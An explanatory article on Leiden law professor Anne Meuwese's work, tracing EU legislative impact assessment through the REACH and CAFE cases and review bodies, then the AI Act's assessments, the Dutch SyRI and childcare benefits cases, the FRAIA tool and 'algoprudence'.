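# Anne Meuwese on impact assessment, from EU lawmaking to government algorithms and the EU AI Act

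## Who is Anne Meuwese, and what is an impact assessment?

Anne Meuwese is professor of Public Law and Governance of Artificial Intelligence at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Her first large subject was impact assessment, the structured study of a planned law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, carries out before proposing it. Much of her work since 2020 concerns government use of algorithms and the EU AI Act, the regulation on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. The AI Act also requires assessments, obliging some companies and public bodies to examine an AI system before they sell or use it. Like the Commission's studies, these assessments are based on the idea that whoever is about to act should first write down the likely effects. It is less clear how much of the experience with the Commission's studies applies to them.

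### From lawmaking to algorithms

Meuwese received her doctorate cum laude from Leiden in February 2008. For her thesis, *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking*, she followed four EU measures, on chemicals, air quality, pre-packaging and data retention, and concluded that impact assessment was becoming a normative force of its own. Kluwer Law International published her book of the same title that year.

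She held postdoctoral posts at Antwerp and Exeter before joining Tilburg University in 2010. She became professor of European and Comparative Public Law there in 2013 and stayed until 2020. Her current staff page, Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese*, mistakenly places those ten years in Leiden. The older version of that page lists Tilburg, and so does the byline of Meuwese (2017), an article on the bodies that review the Commission's impact assessments, from the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board to the EU's Court of Justice. She was therefore still writing about impact assessment nine years after her thesis.

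Meuwese's chair at Leiden dates from 1 November 2020 and is part of SAILS, a university-wide programme on AI. In Leiden University's announcement, *Anne Meuwese appointed Professor of Public Law & Governance of AI*, she said that new technology is always harder for public authorities than for others because of their particular responsibilities towards citizens. She was also curious about using AI to keep watch on the authorities. By then she had written about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020. On 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, she and Johan Wolswinkel, a professor of administrative law at Tilburg, published a first commentary on it.

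In both periods, Meuwese treats constitutional and administrative law as attempts to influence how public bodies behave. A duty to assess impacts is a clear example, because it is a rule about how officials must prepare their decisions.

Since January 2026 she and her Leiden colleague Francien Dechesne have led the project "The Artificial Intelligence Act in action", or AIAction, funded by the Dutch Research Council. According to Leiden University's *Funding for research on AI Act* (2025), they and a postdoctoral researcher study how people in the Netherlands implement and interpret the Act, and what good legislation requires in a field where statistical and computational reasoning dominates. They start from the fact that courts have not yet settled what the Act's norms mean, which leaves the groups that have to work with those norms to interpret them. Meuwese's conference paper on a similar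 theme, *Non-judicial interpretation of AI regulation*, describes the Act in its abstract as "a piece of product safety legislation" with which the EU is trying to tackle a seismic shift in informational power. Her Dutch-language book on generative AI in government and the law is due in early 2027.

### Why the Commission began to assess its proposals

In the EU, the Commission drafts most laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the drafts and vote on them. Until 2002 the Commission examined its drafts with a jumble of tools, each covering one sector or concern. These included environmental assessments, business assessments, forms on the effects on small firms, and gender equality checks. An official could learn how a proposal would affect small firms and rivers, but had no document in which to weigh the two effects against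 each other.

The European Commission made that diagnosis itself in its first instructions to staff, *Impact Assessment in the Commission*. It was also under political pressure from the EU's heads of government, who had asked at summits in Göteborg and Laeken for simpler rules and for the economic, social and environmental effects of proposals to be considered together. The Mandelkern Group, a group of experts on better regulation, had recommended impact assessment and urged governments not to treat regulation as the automatic answer to every problem. Meuwese (2010), in *Two cases of impact assessment in environmental lawmaking*, summarises the aim of impact assessment as repairing a lack of evidence-based decision-making in the EU legislative process.

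The Commission started with a pilot for its 2003 work programme and planned to have the full system running in 2004 or 2005. Every major proposal got a preliminary assessment of a page or two, which the Commission used to choose the proposals that needed an extended one. The Commission instructed staff to begin early and keep revising, and warned them against treating the assessment as a form to complete just before adoption.

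### The steps

The European Commission has revised the procedure several times, but the order of the steps has hardly changed. Its November 2021 guidelines set them out as seven questions. Suppose, for example, that batteries in electric bicycles keep catching fire.

1. *What is the problem?* Officials establish how many fires there are, who suffers from them, what causes them, and whether the number would fall anyway without new EU rules.
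2. *Why should the EU act?* They check whether the EU has the legal power to act and whether member states could deal with the fires well enough on their own.
3. *What should the measure achieve?* They set objectives, for instance half as many fires within ten years. The objectives supply the criteria for comparing options later.
4. *What are the options?* These might run from an information campaign through a voluntary industry standard to a compulsory test before sale.
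5. *What are the impacts, and on whom?* For each serious option they estimate economic, social and environmental effects, including effects on fundamental rights. The yardstick is a "dynamic baseline", meaning the world as it would develop without the measure, which may differ a good deal from the world today.
6. *How do the options compare?* The criteria are effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other policy and proportionality. Officials may name a preferred option but need not.
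7. *How will anyone know whether it worked?* They plan the monitoring and a later evaluation.

Meuwese describes a common pitfall in the fourth step, where officials use the objective to dismiss the lighter options. Their argument is circular: the market needs one set of rules, so only one set of rules will do. The objective should be the benchmark for all the options.

The department in charge of the policy, called a Directorate-General, carries out the impact assessment, and a group from other departments steers it. The public normally gets twelve weeks to comment. The draft report then goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal review body. When *Ex-ante impact assessment in the EU* (Dunne and Eisele, 2020) described the system, three of the Board's seven members came from outside the Commission. The proposal needs a positive opinion from the Board before it can go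 to the other departments for approval. After two negative opinions, only the Commission's vice-president for better regulation can let it through. The Commission publishes the final report and the Board's opinions and sends them to Parliament and Council with the proposal. A research unit in Parliament writes a short appraisal of the report's quality for the committees.

The 2021 guidelines call for an assessment only where the Commission expects significant effects or spending and has a real choice between options. The exception for urgent proposals is contested. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three proposals, on corporate due diligence, migrant smuggling and farm policy, for which the Commission had skipped steps such as impact assessments and public consultations because it considered the matters urgent. In reply to her recommendations,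 the Commission promised in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) to assess urgent proposals where feasible and otherwise to publish a shorter analysis within three months of adopting the proposal. It also wants more assessments overall, each concentrating on the few effects that matter most.

The assessment is also limited because it describes the proposal, and the final law may differ. Parliament and Council have committed to assessing their own substantial amendments when they think it appropriate and necessary. According to the Commission, Parliament has stopped doing so and the Council never began.

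### Why it is not cost-benefit analysis

Meuwese describes cost-benefit analysis as a method for reaching a decision, and impact assessment as a highly structured process for forming policy. Cost-benefit analysis is at most one component of that process. In a full cost-benefit analysis, the analyst puts a money value on every effect, adds up gains and losses, and recommends the option with the largest surplus. In an impact assessment of the bicycle case, officials can report the number of deaths prevented without converting it into euros. They must also set out who gains and who loses, which a single total would hide.

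The distinction is less firm in practice than on paper. The Commission told its staff in 2002 that decision-makers want the "gain" to exceed the "pain", which is cost-benefit reasoning. By 2010, Meuwese had noticed that the emphasis had moved somewhat towards quantifiable targets, such as cutting administrative burdens. The 2021 guidelines call for numbers wherever possible, and the 2026 plans give figures and statistics a prominent role. Still, none of this amounts to a formula for choosing the best option.

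"Impact Assessment is an aid to political decision, not a substitute for it," the Commission wrote in 2002, and the Commission, Parliament and Council took the same position in a joint agreement in 2016. Suppose the compulsory battery test prevents the most fires but makes the cheapest bicycles unaffordable for some buyers. An assessment can estimate both effects, but how to weigh them is a question of values, and in a democracy that question belongs to people whom voters can remove. Meuwese describes impact assessment as walking a fine line between overriding democratic decisions and correcting a shortage of evidence. The drawback of leaving the decision to politicians is that they can ignore the assessment altogether.

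### Five instruments with similar names

Four other instruments are easy to confuse with the Commission's impact assessment, especially in discussions of AI.

A *data protection impact assessment* is required by the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. *Algorithmic impact assessment* is a looser term for any study of what an algorithmic system is likely to do to people. Some governments, such as Canada's, require their own departments to carry out such a study. Others offer a voluntary aid, such as the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the Dutch government in 2021. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a similarly named *fundamental-rights impact assessment* (FRIA) from certain deployers, meaning organisations that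 use a high-risk AI system under their own authority.

The *conformity assessment* comes from product law, where manufacturers of toys and lifts have long had to show that their goods meet EU requirements. In an article from Leiden University (2023), Meuwese said the Commission had used a "very standard toolbox" for AI, reasoning that AI, too, can count as a product. The provider, the party that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, is responsible for the assessment.

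The comparison below does not come from Meuwese.

| Instrument | Who carries it out | What it examines | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's impact assessment | The Commission department in charge | A problem, the policy options and their likely effects | Before the Commission adopts a proposal | Parliament, Council and the public |
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Risks to people from the use of their data | Before that use begins | Mainly the organisation itself; the privacy regulator if a high risk remains |
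| Algorithmic impact assessment | Usually the organisation that builds or uses the system | Likely effects of the system on people | Before or during use | Varies; Canada's government publishes the results |
| FRIA | Certain deployers of high-risk AI systems | Risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected | Before first use | The supervisory authority, which the deployer must notify |
| Conformity assessment | The provider, sometimes with an outside body | Whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements | Before the system goes on the market or into service | Authorities on request; buyers see a declaration and a CE mark |

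The Commission's impact assessment, in the first row, differs most from the rest because it examines a law before legislators vote on it. The other four examine a system that an organisation wants to supply or use, under existing laws. Of these four, the conformity assessment differs somewhat from the other three because it checks the system against a list of requirements and involves no open question about effects.

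All five can affect a single piece of software. A municipality might want an AI system to help decide who qualifies for a benefit, a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Years earlier, the Commission assessed the impact of the planned Act and could in principle have advised against such a law. The company that built the system has to complete the conformity assessment. The municipality has to do the FRIA and, because it handles sensitive personal data, very probably a data protection impact assessment. It may also work through FRAIA with its staff. It can still decide not to use the system, but it makes that decision itself, based largely on documents that it or its supplier wrote. The Commission's report, by contrast, goes to a parliament that had no part in writing it.

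## What did Meuwese find that impact assessments do in EU lawmaking?

The Commission calls its impact assessment an aid to political decision-making, which leaves open how politicians should use the report. Meuwese distinguishes five uses as ideal types, which real cases mix. The battery test for electric bicycles can illustrate each one.

- *Speaking truth to power.* The assessment finds the right solution and lawmakers ought to adopt it. If the compulsory test comes out best, a vote against it is a mistake.
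- *Giving reasons.* The report explains why the Commission proposes the test. Meuwese notes two difficulties: the Commission already attaches an explanatory memorandum to each proposal, and the reasons may need updating after the final vote.
- *Providing a forum for stakeholders.* Manufacturers, cyclists and fire brigades bring their own figures and objections. What counts is that they take part.
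- *Structuring the discourse.* The same people take part, but what counts is the quality of the argument. Strict procedural rules push them to argue on the merits and not just for advantage.
- *Highlighting trade-offs.* The report sets out what each option would gain and cost, and the politicians choose.

People who agree that lawmaking needs more evidence can still disagree about which of these uses of impact assessment is proper. Two of the four cases in Meuwese's thesis show how much the answer matters.

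### REACH: studies as bargaining material

REACH, the EU regulation on the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals, replaced a system that almost everyone considered unjust. Chemicals already on the market before 1981 had faced much lighter rules than newer ones, so little was known about their dangers, and firms that introduced new chemicals were at a disadvantage. REACH required industry to register some 30,000 substances and supply information on their properties.

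The debate had lasted five years when the Commission published its official assessment in October 2003. Meuwese sees a dilemma of timing here. The Commission had made some of the fundamental choices earlier, when the available assessments were too sketchy to support them. The 2003 report was precise, but by then there was little room to change the proposal. On proportionality (whether a law goes further than it needs to), the report contained little more than an assurance that its drafters had taken great care. The circular argument against lighter options that Meuwese calls a common pitfall also comes from this report.

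Estimates of the cost varied widely, although most major studies put direct costs at a few billion euros. The Commission had only a rough calculation of the health benefits, about €50 billion over 30 years, which it did not want people to treat as an estimate. The argument therefore concentrated on costs. Under pressure from industry federations, the Commission agreed in March 2004 to further studies of the effects on business, and the consultancy KPMG carried out the main one. Environmental organisations sat on the group that supervised the work, but they complained that the method left out benefits to business and exaggerated the costs of testing, and that they could not see key parts of the study.

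By October 2004 there were 36 impact assessments of REACH. In June 2005, the minister chairing the Council's talks spoke of 50. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained that they had almost as many assessments as position papers. One MEP accused two industry associations of still putting the cost of testing at €7 billion, although the best estimate in a 2002 assessment was €3.6 billion, in a range of €1.4 to €7 billion.

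Meuwese concludes that many participants treated impact assessment as a forum for stakeholders. This helped win over some large stakeholders, because the studies refuted the most extreme cost figures and showed that REACH could be made substantially cheaper. But industry could pay for many more studies than environmental groups could, which discredited the process in some participants' eyes. In *Embedding consultation procedures* (2011), Meuwese points out that powerful organisations generally find it easier to get access to an open consultation, because they have the money and the expertise.

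In the Council, the studies contributed more to negotiation than to deliberation, and officials told Meuwese that the studies no longer played a role after a certain point. The precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the science is settled, featured in the early plans for REACH but was conspicuously absent from the later debates.

### CAFE: good numbers and no decision rule

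The assessment for Clean Air for Europe (CAFE), the programme behind the Commission's 2005 strategy on air pollution, started from a much better position. Scientists had spent years on the models. Industry, environmental groups and national experts had discussed the assumptions as well as the data. Most of them accepted the results, and the dispute was about how to act on them.

The Commission's chosen option would bring benefits of €42 billion a year at a cost of about €7.1 billion, and would prevent 62,000 premature deaths. IEEP (2022), a briefing on the strategy, notes that the €42 billion covers only health, since the Commission put no figure on the environmental benefits. A more ambitious option in the same assessment would have prevented 74,000 deaths. Meuwese does not give its cost, but she reports that its benefits still exceeded its costs by a significant factor. She also reports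 that beyond a certain level of ambition, costs rose sharply while benefits grew only a little.

If the aim is the largest surplus, the ambitious option was better only if its extra benefits over the Commission's chosen option exceeded its extra costs. It is not enough that its total benefits exceeded its total costs. An option that cost €20 billion and brought €50 billion in benefits would meet that test, but its surplus of €30 billion would be smaller than the chosen option's €35 billion. The break-even point can be estimated with a rough calculation, which is not Meuwese's. The chosen option's benefits, including the value of avoided illness, come to about €680,000 for each death prevented. At that rate, preventing the additional 12,000 deaths would be worth about €8 billion a year. The ambitious option would therefore have the larger surplus only if it cost less than about €8 billion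 more than the chosen option, or roughly €15 billion in total.

But choosing the option with the largest surplus is only one possible rule, and people who accept every number in the report could still choose differently. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible, provided that benefits exceed costs, would take the ambitious option, while someone who wants the most health for each euro would take the cheaper one.

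Concawe (2006), a study from the oil industry's research body, criticised the cost-benefit analysis for lacking this kind of marginal comparison and disputed how it valued lives. Environmental organisations argued in a position paper published by Transport & Environment (2006) that a much higher ambition was both necessary and cost-effective, because about 230,000 people a year would still die prematurely under the strategy.

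The Commission was divided as well. Its environment department thought the assessment supported the ambitious option. Günter Verheugen, the Commissioner for Enterprise, and his department thought the additional benefits were too small to justify the costs to business. According to Agence Europe's *Commission presents its thematic strategy to improve air quality at reasonable costs* (2005), the row delayed the strategy from July to September. Dorette Corbey, the MEP in charge of the file, found the data convincing. She asked why the Commission had settled on this level of ambition but did not get an explicit answer.

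Meuwese argues that Parliament implied that cost-benefit analysis should have decided the matter, whereas the Commission had implicitly looked for a cost-effective option. The Commission was entitled to do so, since the assessment was never meant to replace political judgement. But the assessment let everyone see that the Commission had passed over a more ambitious option. Meuwese sees the case as a glimpse of how highlighting trade-offs might work, and thinks the Commission could have avoided part of the controversy by stating its criterion in the report. That seems right, though Verheugen and the environmental groups would still have disagreed about the criterion.

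### A norm of its own

Meuwese warns against taking these two cases as typical, because both were exceptional and came early in the system's life. In her thesis, she still concludes more generally that impact assessment was becoming a "self-standing normative force" in EU lawmaking, meaning that it had started to influence how people thought laws should be made, although no treaty required it. Some critics in the CAFE debate even asked whether the Commission was obliged to propose the option with the greater benefits.

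The thesis contrasts two ways of understanding this force. As *soft constitutional law*, impact assessment is one of the rules on who takes part in lawmaking and what the institutions owe one another, though no court enforces it directly. As *meta-regulation*, it is one of the rules about making rules. *Better Regulation as Soft Law* (2022) describes meta-regulation as governing rules throughout their life cycle. On the constitutional reading, the unexplained choice in CAFE would be a failure to account to Parliament. On the other reading, it would be a defect in the preparation of the proposal, which the Commission could correct by improving its guidelines.

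Meuwese studied the subject further in a research project called METARULES. One example of a meta-rule in its description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, is that a proposal may go ahead only with an impact assessment. Such rules deal with some of the same matters as constitutions, including who gets access to the legislative process, but they come from ideas about good regulation rather than the traditional idea of democratic lawmaking. According to the CORDIS summary of the results, some of them influence legislation even though they stand outside the usual hierarchy of legal norms.

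Meuwese and Radaelli (2010), in *Hard questions, hard solutions*, argue that the EU adopted this procedure as a second-best solution. Member states, MEPs and business groups wanted more control over the Commission, while the Commission defended its right to initiate laws. There was also no agreement on how much power the Commission's central secretariat should have over its departments, or on what kind of economy EU policy should promote. But they could agree on a procedure, because everyone could hope to gain from it. Meuwese and Radaelli call this proceduralisation, and describe it as an agreement to postpone disagreement.

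The disagreement then continued as a technical dispute, as lobby groups learned to produce counter-assessments. Some interviewees in Brussels complained that the Commission presented its reports as almost conclusive, so that an MEP who rejected a proposal seemed to be rejecting the evidence too. Meuwese and Radaelli warn that assessment can become another arena for lobbying or, at the other extreme, a form that officials fill in and nobody reads.

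They also found signs of a better effect, which they call unintended learning. Departments had hired analysts and begun to examine each other's plans. When a proposal seemed to contradict the Commission President's approach to regulation, the secretariat could ask for more caution and analysis by remarking that the idea would not survive a thorough assessment. This evidence was preliminary and came from interviews and case studies. In a broader test, *Regulatory Quality in the European Commission and the UK* (Fritsch, Radaelli and colleagues, 2012) scored 251 Commission assessments from 2005 to 2010. It found that quality had risen steadily and that the exercise was more than perfunctory, though a good score does not show that anyone used the assessment to make a decision.

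### Who checks the assessments?

Departments may be tempted to treat an impact assessment as a form to fill in, so somebody has to check their work. *Regulatory Review of European Commission Impact Assessments* (Meuwese, 2017) compares four bodies that do this. A reviewer can check whether the department did the analysis and explained it (procedural review) or whether the analysis is correct (substantive review). Most of the review Meuwese found was procedural.

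The Regulatory Scrutiny Board sees every draft impact assessment. Meuwese and a co-author, Gomtsian, analysed opinions that its predecessor, the Impact Assessment Board, issued in 2010 and 2011. More than 75% of the comments on subsidiarity (whether the EU should act instead of the member states) were procedural, as were about 97% of those on proportionality. In a typical comment, the Board told the department to explain better why the EU needed to act, or to present the evidence on all the options and not only the one it preferred. When the Commission turned the Board into a panel of full-time experts in 2015, Meuwese expected it to pay more attention to substance, but the first signs suggested that the focus on procedure persisted.

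Procedural comments can still improve a report. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025) rated 143 assessments from 2019 to 2024 on a scale of 1 to 5 in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, a study by the European Parliament's research service. Assessments that fully addressed the Board's comments averaged 3.7, and those that partly addressed them averaged 3.3. The comments may not explain the difference, since a capable department may both write better reports and follow advice more closely. Many final reports addressed the comments only in part.

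The European Court of Auditors, which examines how the EU spends its money, reviewed the system as a whole in a 2010 report, drawing on over 100 assessments and about 190 interviews. It found that the Commission often decided to go ahead with a proposal before the assessment began, which helps explain why the assessments treated alternatives so superficially. Meuwese thinks the auditors are well placed to judge substance, such as whether a measure is likely to be effective, but they have rarely examined individual assessments.

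In the European Ombudsman's best-known case on impact assessment, the complainants wanted the Commission to study the human-rights effects of its planned trade agreement with Vietnam. The Commission thought this unnecessary because it had already carried out a sustainability study in 2009 for a possible agreement with the whole of South-East Asia. The Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended in March 2015 that the Commission carry out a human-rights assessment without further delay, but the Commission refused. The Ombudsman could only add a critical remark when closing the case in February 2016, because the parties had already concluded the agreement.

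In another case, about telecoms rules, the Board had twice rejected the draft assessment. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the guidelines only required the final report to explain briefly how the Board's recommendations had changed it. Meuwese calls this approach surprisingly formalistic. It leaves complainants with a heavy burden of proof.

Nobody can ask the Court of Justice to annul an impact assessment, but the Court can use one when it reviews the law that followed. In *Afton Chemical* (2010) it held that the institutions must be able to show that they actually exercised their discretion, which means considering all the relevant factors. This kind of procedural review can lead to annulment. ClientEarth's *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026) recounts that in 2006 the Court annulled part of a regulation on cotton because the preparatory studies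 had left out labour costs.

Meuwese's article wrongly says that problems with the impact assessment contributed to the finding of a violation in *Vodafone* (2010). The Court found no violation and upheld the EU's price caps on mobile calls made abroad. Its own press release is headed *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010). The Court did refer to the assessment when it examined proportionality, so the case is still an example of judges using an impact assessment, though not of judges striking down a law because its assessment was flawed.

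The Court was more explicit in 2019, in a case brought by the Czech Republic. It said that an assessment must as a rule take place when a proposal is likely to have significant effects. The legislature can do without one in a particular situation if it has enough other information to judge proportionality.

### Fundamental rights, and proposals without an assessment

None of these reviewers has made sure that assessments cover people's rights. Meuwese's 2017 article reports a study by Smismans and Minto, who read 35 Commission assessments from 2011 to 2014. They looked for six subjects that every assessment should at least consider: fundamental rights, gender, discrimination, social policy, the environment and consumers. Only three assessments mentioned all six. Gender and discrimination were missing especially often.

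Meuwese also wrote a chapter with F. Kartner on how the preparation of EU legislation responds to effects on fundamental rights. The 2017 article cites the chapter on the Board's preference for better reporting and explanation, and on the Court's demand for some evidence-based reasoning. Neither point shows how often assessments examine rights properly. More recently, Anglmayer and colleagues found that only 7% of the 143 assessments they studied addressed effects on gender equality, even partially.

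Their overall verdict was milder, with an average score of 3.5, between "satisfactory" and "good". Quality had improved since the previous parliamentary term, but the assessments still quantified costs more often (42%) than benefits (26%). In a third of them, the alternatives were not entirely realistic.

These scores cover only the assessments that the Commission wrote. Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, puts the share of ordinary legislative proposals with an assessment at about 60% in recent years. None of the eight "omnibus" packages of 2025, which were meant to simplify existing laws, had one. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that opposes skipping assessments, cites a count by Parliament's research service in which 18 of 80 proposals since December 2024 had an impact assessment. For 25 of the other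 62, the Commission had published or promised a less formal analysis. The Commissioner responsible, Valdis Dombrovskis, replied that some proposals were urgent, and that others had no significant effects or left no choice between options.

ClientEarth also describes a workshop that the Commission held in January 2026 on its environmental omnibus. A consultant presented the savings authorities could expect from lighter requirements. Someone asked about the costs, for example to public health. The consultant had not studied them and suggested looking in the impact assessment, unaware that the Commission had not made one.

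## How does Meuwese think government algorithms should be checked?

### The benefits scandal and SyRI

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority made parents repay all their childcare benefit over small discrepancies in their applications or accounts. This all-or-nothing approach began in a traditional bureaucracy, but a computer model later helped choose which applications officials checked. *De A is van algoritme* (al Khatib, Lokin and colleagues, 2024), an article Meuwese co-wrote, explains that the model learned from past applications, which officials had labelled as correct or incorrect, by looking for features associated with errors. Errors had turned up more often among parents who paid only a small share of the childcare costs themselves, so the model treated a small contribution as a sign of risk. The automated selection also led to large-scale checks on parents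 without Dutch nationality.

Judges saw one repayment order at a time, so they could ask whether a particular parent owed the money but could not see how the selection affected parents as a group. Meuwese and her co-authors think this is partly why the effects stayed hidden for so long.

Soon after taking up her Leiden chair in November 2020, Meuwese told a regional newspaper that the government should thoroughly examine any new technology it wants to use. According to Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese on use of AI by public authorities*, she saw the scandal as an extreme example of something that often goes wrong. She did not reject the technology, since a properly programmed system could also help recognise and prevent discrimination.

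She had already written about the SyRI judgment of February 2020. SyRI linked data from the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies to flag possible fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not establish exactly what SyRI did or whether the safeguards against bias were sufficient. The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life.

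Meuwese (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time*, called this an important step but argued that, because SyRI was such a clear-cut case, the judgment "merely sets the stage for the next judicial battle". The court had explained why this system fell short without setting conditions for a lawful one. The government gave up little by accepting the judgment, since only a handful of municipalities were using SyRI and a newspaper had reported that it had not uncovered a single case of fraud. An appeal could have led to more concrete limits.

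She called the case a wake-up call, above all for the legislature. Neither chamber of parliament had debated the substance of the SyRI rules, although the Council of State, which advises on bills, had warned about them. Meanwhile, the government was promoting a bill that would allow more kinds of data-sharing partnerships on an equally narrow legal basis.

### What FRAIA asks

Public bodies can use FRAIA to examine an algorithm before they put it into use. It was written by Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis, not by Meuwese. The English edition, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), is 99 pages long and contains questions that a team discusses and answers in writing. For example, a municipality could use it when considering a model to select welfare recipients for re-examination, a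 check on whether they still qualify.

- *Part 1: why?* The team describes the problem, the objective, the public values involved, the legal basis and who is responsible. It has to explain why an algorithm would work better than a process without one.
- *Part 2A: input.* This part covers the data. The team asks whether the municipality's records are good enough and how it will store them.
- *Part 2B: throughput.* Here the team discusses the algorithm itself, including how accurate it is and whether anyone can explain its results.
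- *Part 3: how?* The team decides what officials will do with the scores, who will supervise them, and how the municipality will evaluate the system and inform the public.
- *Part 4: fundamental rights.* The team identifies the rights that the system affects, judges how serious the interference is, and asks whether the municipality can justify it. If it cannot, the team looks for safeguards or alternatives and goes through the process again.

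Part 1 of FRAIA applies the principles of the Dutch government's own framework for assessing policy and legislation to algorithms. One weakness FRAIA shares with many internal studies is that the team can judge how seriously the model interferes with welfare recipients' rights without anyone there to represent them. A legal adviser, a project leader and an expert on the policy area take part throughout, but FRAIA suggests a citizens' panel or an interest group only for Part 1, and only as an option.

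### Fifteen pilots

In 2023, Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government pool of IT specialists, guided public bodies through FRAIA for the ministry. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen cases. Eight came from municipalities, and others from the tax administration, the military police, the education inspectorate and two provinces. The organisers had wanted only municipalities, but too few applied.

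The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with half an hour each for an introduction and an evaluation. Between three and twenty people attended each session, and the report recommends four to eight. Five hours was ample for many cases. In others, participants had time to discuss data quality or the algorithm's performance only in the abstract.

Sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised. They heard why colleagues had made certain design choices and said they better understood why fundamental rights mattered. Even when no fundamental right was at stake, the discussion sometimes raised ethical objections serious enough for the team to take the case back to the people responsible.

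Some participants also could not tell whether their technology was an algorithm, or whether it affected a fundamental right. They did not know when an answer was good enough. The vast majority of organisations found that the questions overlapped with those of a data protection impact assessment. Several outside developers said they would have to charge their clients for the extra time.

The positive reactions are weak evidence that FRAIA improves algorithms. The organisations had volunteered, which also made them less likely to bring a very risky or controversial system. The evaluation recorded what participants thought of the process, and the Utrecht facilitators in principle had no access to the completed documents. Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or were using, so many of the important choices had been made before the assessment began, as with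 the Commission's late report on REACH.

Straatman and colleagues warn against treating FRAIA as a form to fill in or a certificate. "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates," they write. If the team concludes that a system does disproportionate harm, the organisation has reason to change or stop it, but a favourable conclusion does not mean the system should go ahead.

Muis and other Utrecht facilitators drew on the same fifteen cases in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025) and called for an informal community where organisations could share practical advice on using FRAIA. Both publications come from people close to the tool, and an outside evaluation would carry more weight. Utrecht University and the research firm Dialogic have since developed a new version. According to Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026), public bodies can use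 the new version to meet the AI Act's duty to carry out a FRIA.

### Algoprudence: judging real cases in public

Meuwese has written little about FRAIA. None of the titles on her Leiden University publication list mentions it or algorithmic impact assessment. The two closest are a 2021 article on the Dutch framework for checking digitalisation in legislation and a 2022 study of digitalisation and administrative law for the European Parliament. Her later work cites the 2022 study when discussing how hard it is to turn statistical reasoning into legal reasoning, a problem for any check on algorithms.

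She does comment on FRAIA in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (2024), an article with Jurriaan Parie and Ariën Voogt, who run the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit. The three describe FRAIA as fairly abstract and procedural. It helps an organisation map the effects on people's rights but gives no guidance on how to weigh them. They see a good reason for this, because the right balance depends on the context. But the municipality still has to strike that balance, and FRAIA gives it no earlier decisions to learn from.

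They propose "algoprudence", a word modelled on jurisprudence. A panel examines a real algorithm and publishes a reasoned judgement on the difficult questions. Other organisations can then apply the reasoning to their own systems, and critics can respond to it. The panel does not need to be a court, and nobody has to start a lawsuit.

The article compares two municipal systems. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model that scored welfare recipients on more than 60 characteristics and selected some of them for re-examination. Amsterdam started a pilot in 2022 with a model that scored new applications, and decided in early 2024 not to adopt it.

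Amsterdam's model scored each characteristic separately and added up the scores, so an official could see, for example, that someone's housing situation had counted for more than their income. It was much harder to say why a particular housing situation earned a particular score. Rotterdam's model combined all the characteristics in one complex calculation, which made it difficult even for experts to work out what any single one had contributed. Rotterdam had chosen this type of model because it performed best in tests, and gave no further reasons.

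Dutch law already requires public bodies to give reasons, prepare decisions carefully and act without bias. These principles settle some questions about the two systems. For instance, Rotterdam's training data were not representative of young people, which was plainly a defect. But the principles do not settle whether a municipality may use someone's number of children or an official's impression of how assertive that person is. They also do not settle what to do about proxies, which are apparently neutral characteristics closely related to a protected one. In Rotterdam, low literacy and postcode were both fairly strongly correlated with a migration background. Dropping every correlated characteristic would not solve the problem, because all characteristics are correlated with a protected one to some degree.

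Algorithm Audit put these questions about Rotterdam to a panel of experts and stakeholders. In its 2023 advice, the panel accepted algorithmic profiling for welfare re-examination under strict conditions, preferably alongside manual profiling and random samples. A random sample shows how common errors are among people the model would not have picked. The panel rejected Rotterdam's type of model as too hard to explain and set a standard for how explainable a model must be. It also listed which characteristics a municipality could and could not responsibly use, and explained why.

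This gives the next municipality much more guidance than a blank form. Meuwese and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that others are already using the advice. Such judgements could also help a court decide what careful preparation requires, or give councillors a standard for questioning their own municipality.

Nobody has to follow these judgements. Meuwese and colleagues defend this by arguing that a law would often be too rigid. A ban on Rotterdam's type of model, for example, would also cover cases where its advantages outweighed the drawbacks, and could remain in force after the technical problem had been solved. The article leaves open whether anyone may issue judgements or only recognised bodies. This matters because, if two panels disagree, a municipality can choose the judgement that suits it. Meuwese and her co-authors are also close to their main example, since Parie and Voogt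 are directors of Algorithm Audit and Meuwese sits on its advisory board, as the article discloses. The panel gave its advice about two years after Rotterdam had stopped using the model, so the advice may help other municipalities but came too late for the people whom Rotterdam had selected.

### A duty to explain the algorithm

Ola al Khatib, Mariette Lokin, Robbert Bruggeman and Meuwese propose adding a binding rule to the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how Dutch public bodies take decisions. Article 3:47 already requires a public body to give its reasons when it announces a decision. Under the proposal, if a municipality re-examined a woman's benefit and cut it, the letter would also have to tell her that a model had selected her file. It would explain in plain language how the model works, and say why the municipality uses it, which of her data it used, and which legal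 provisions it rests on.

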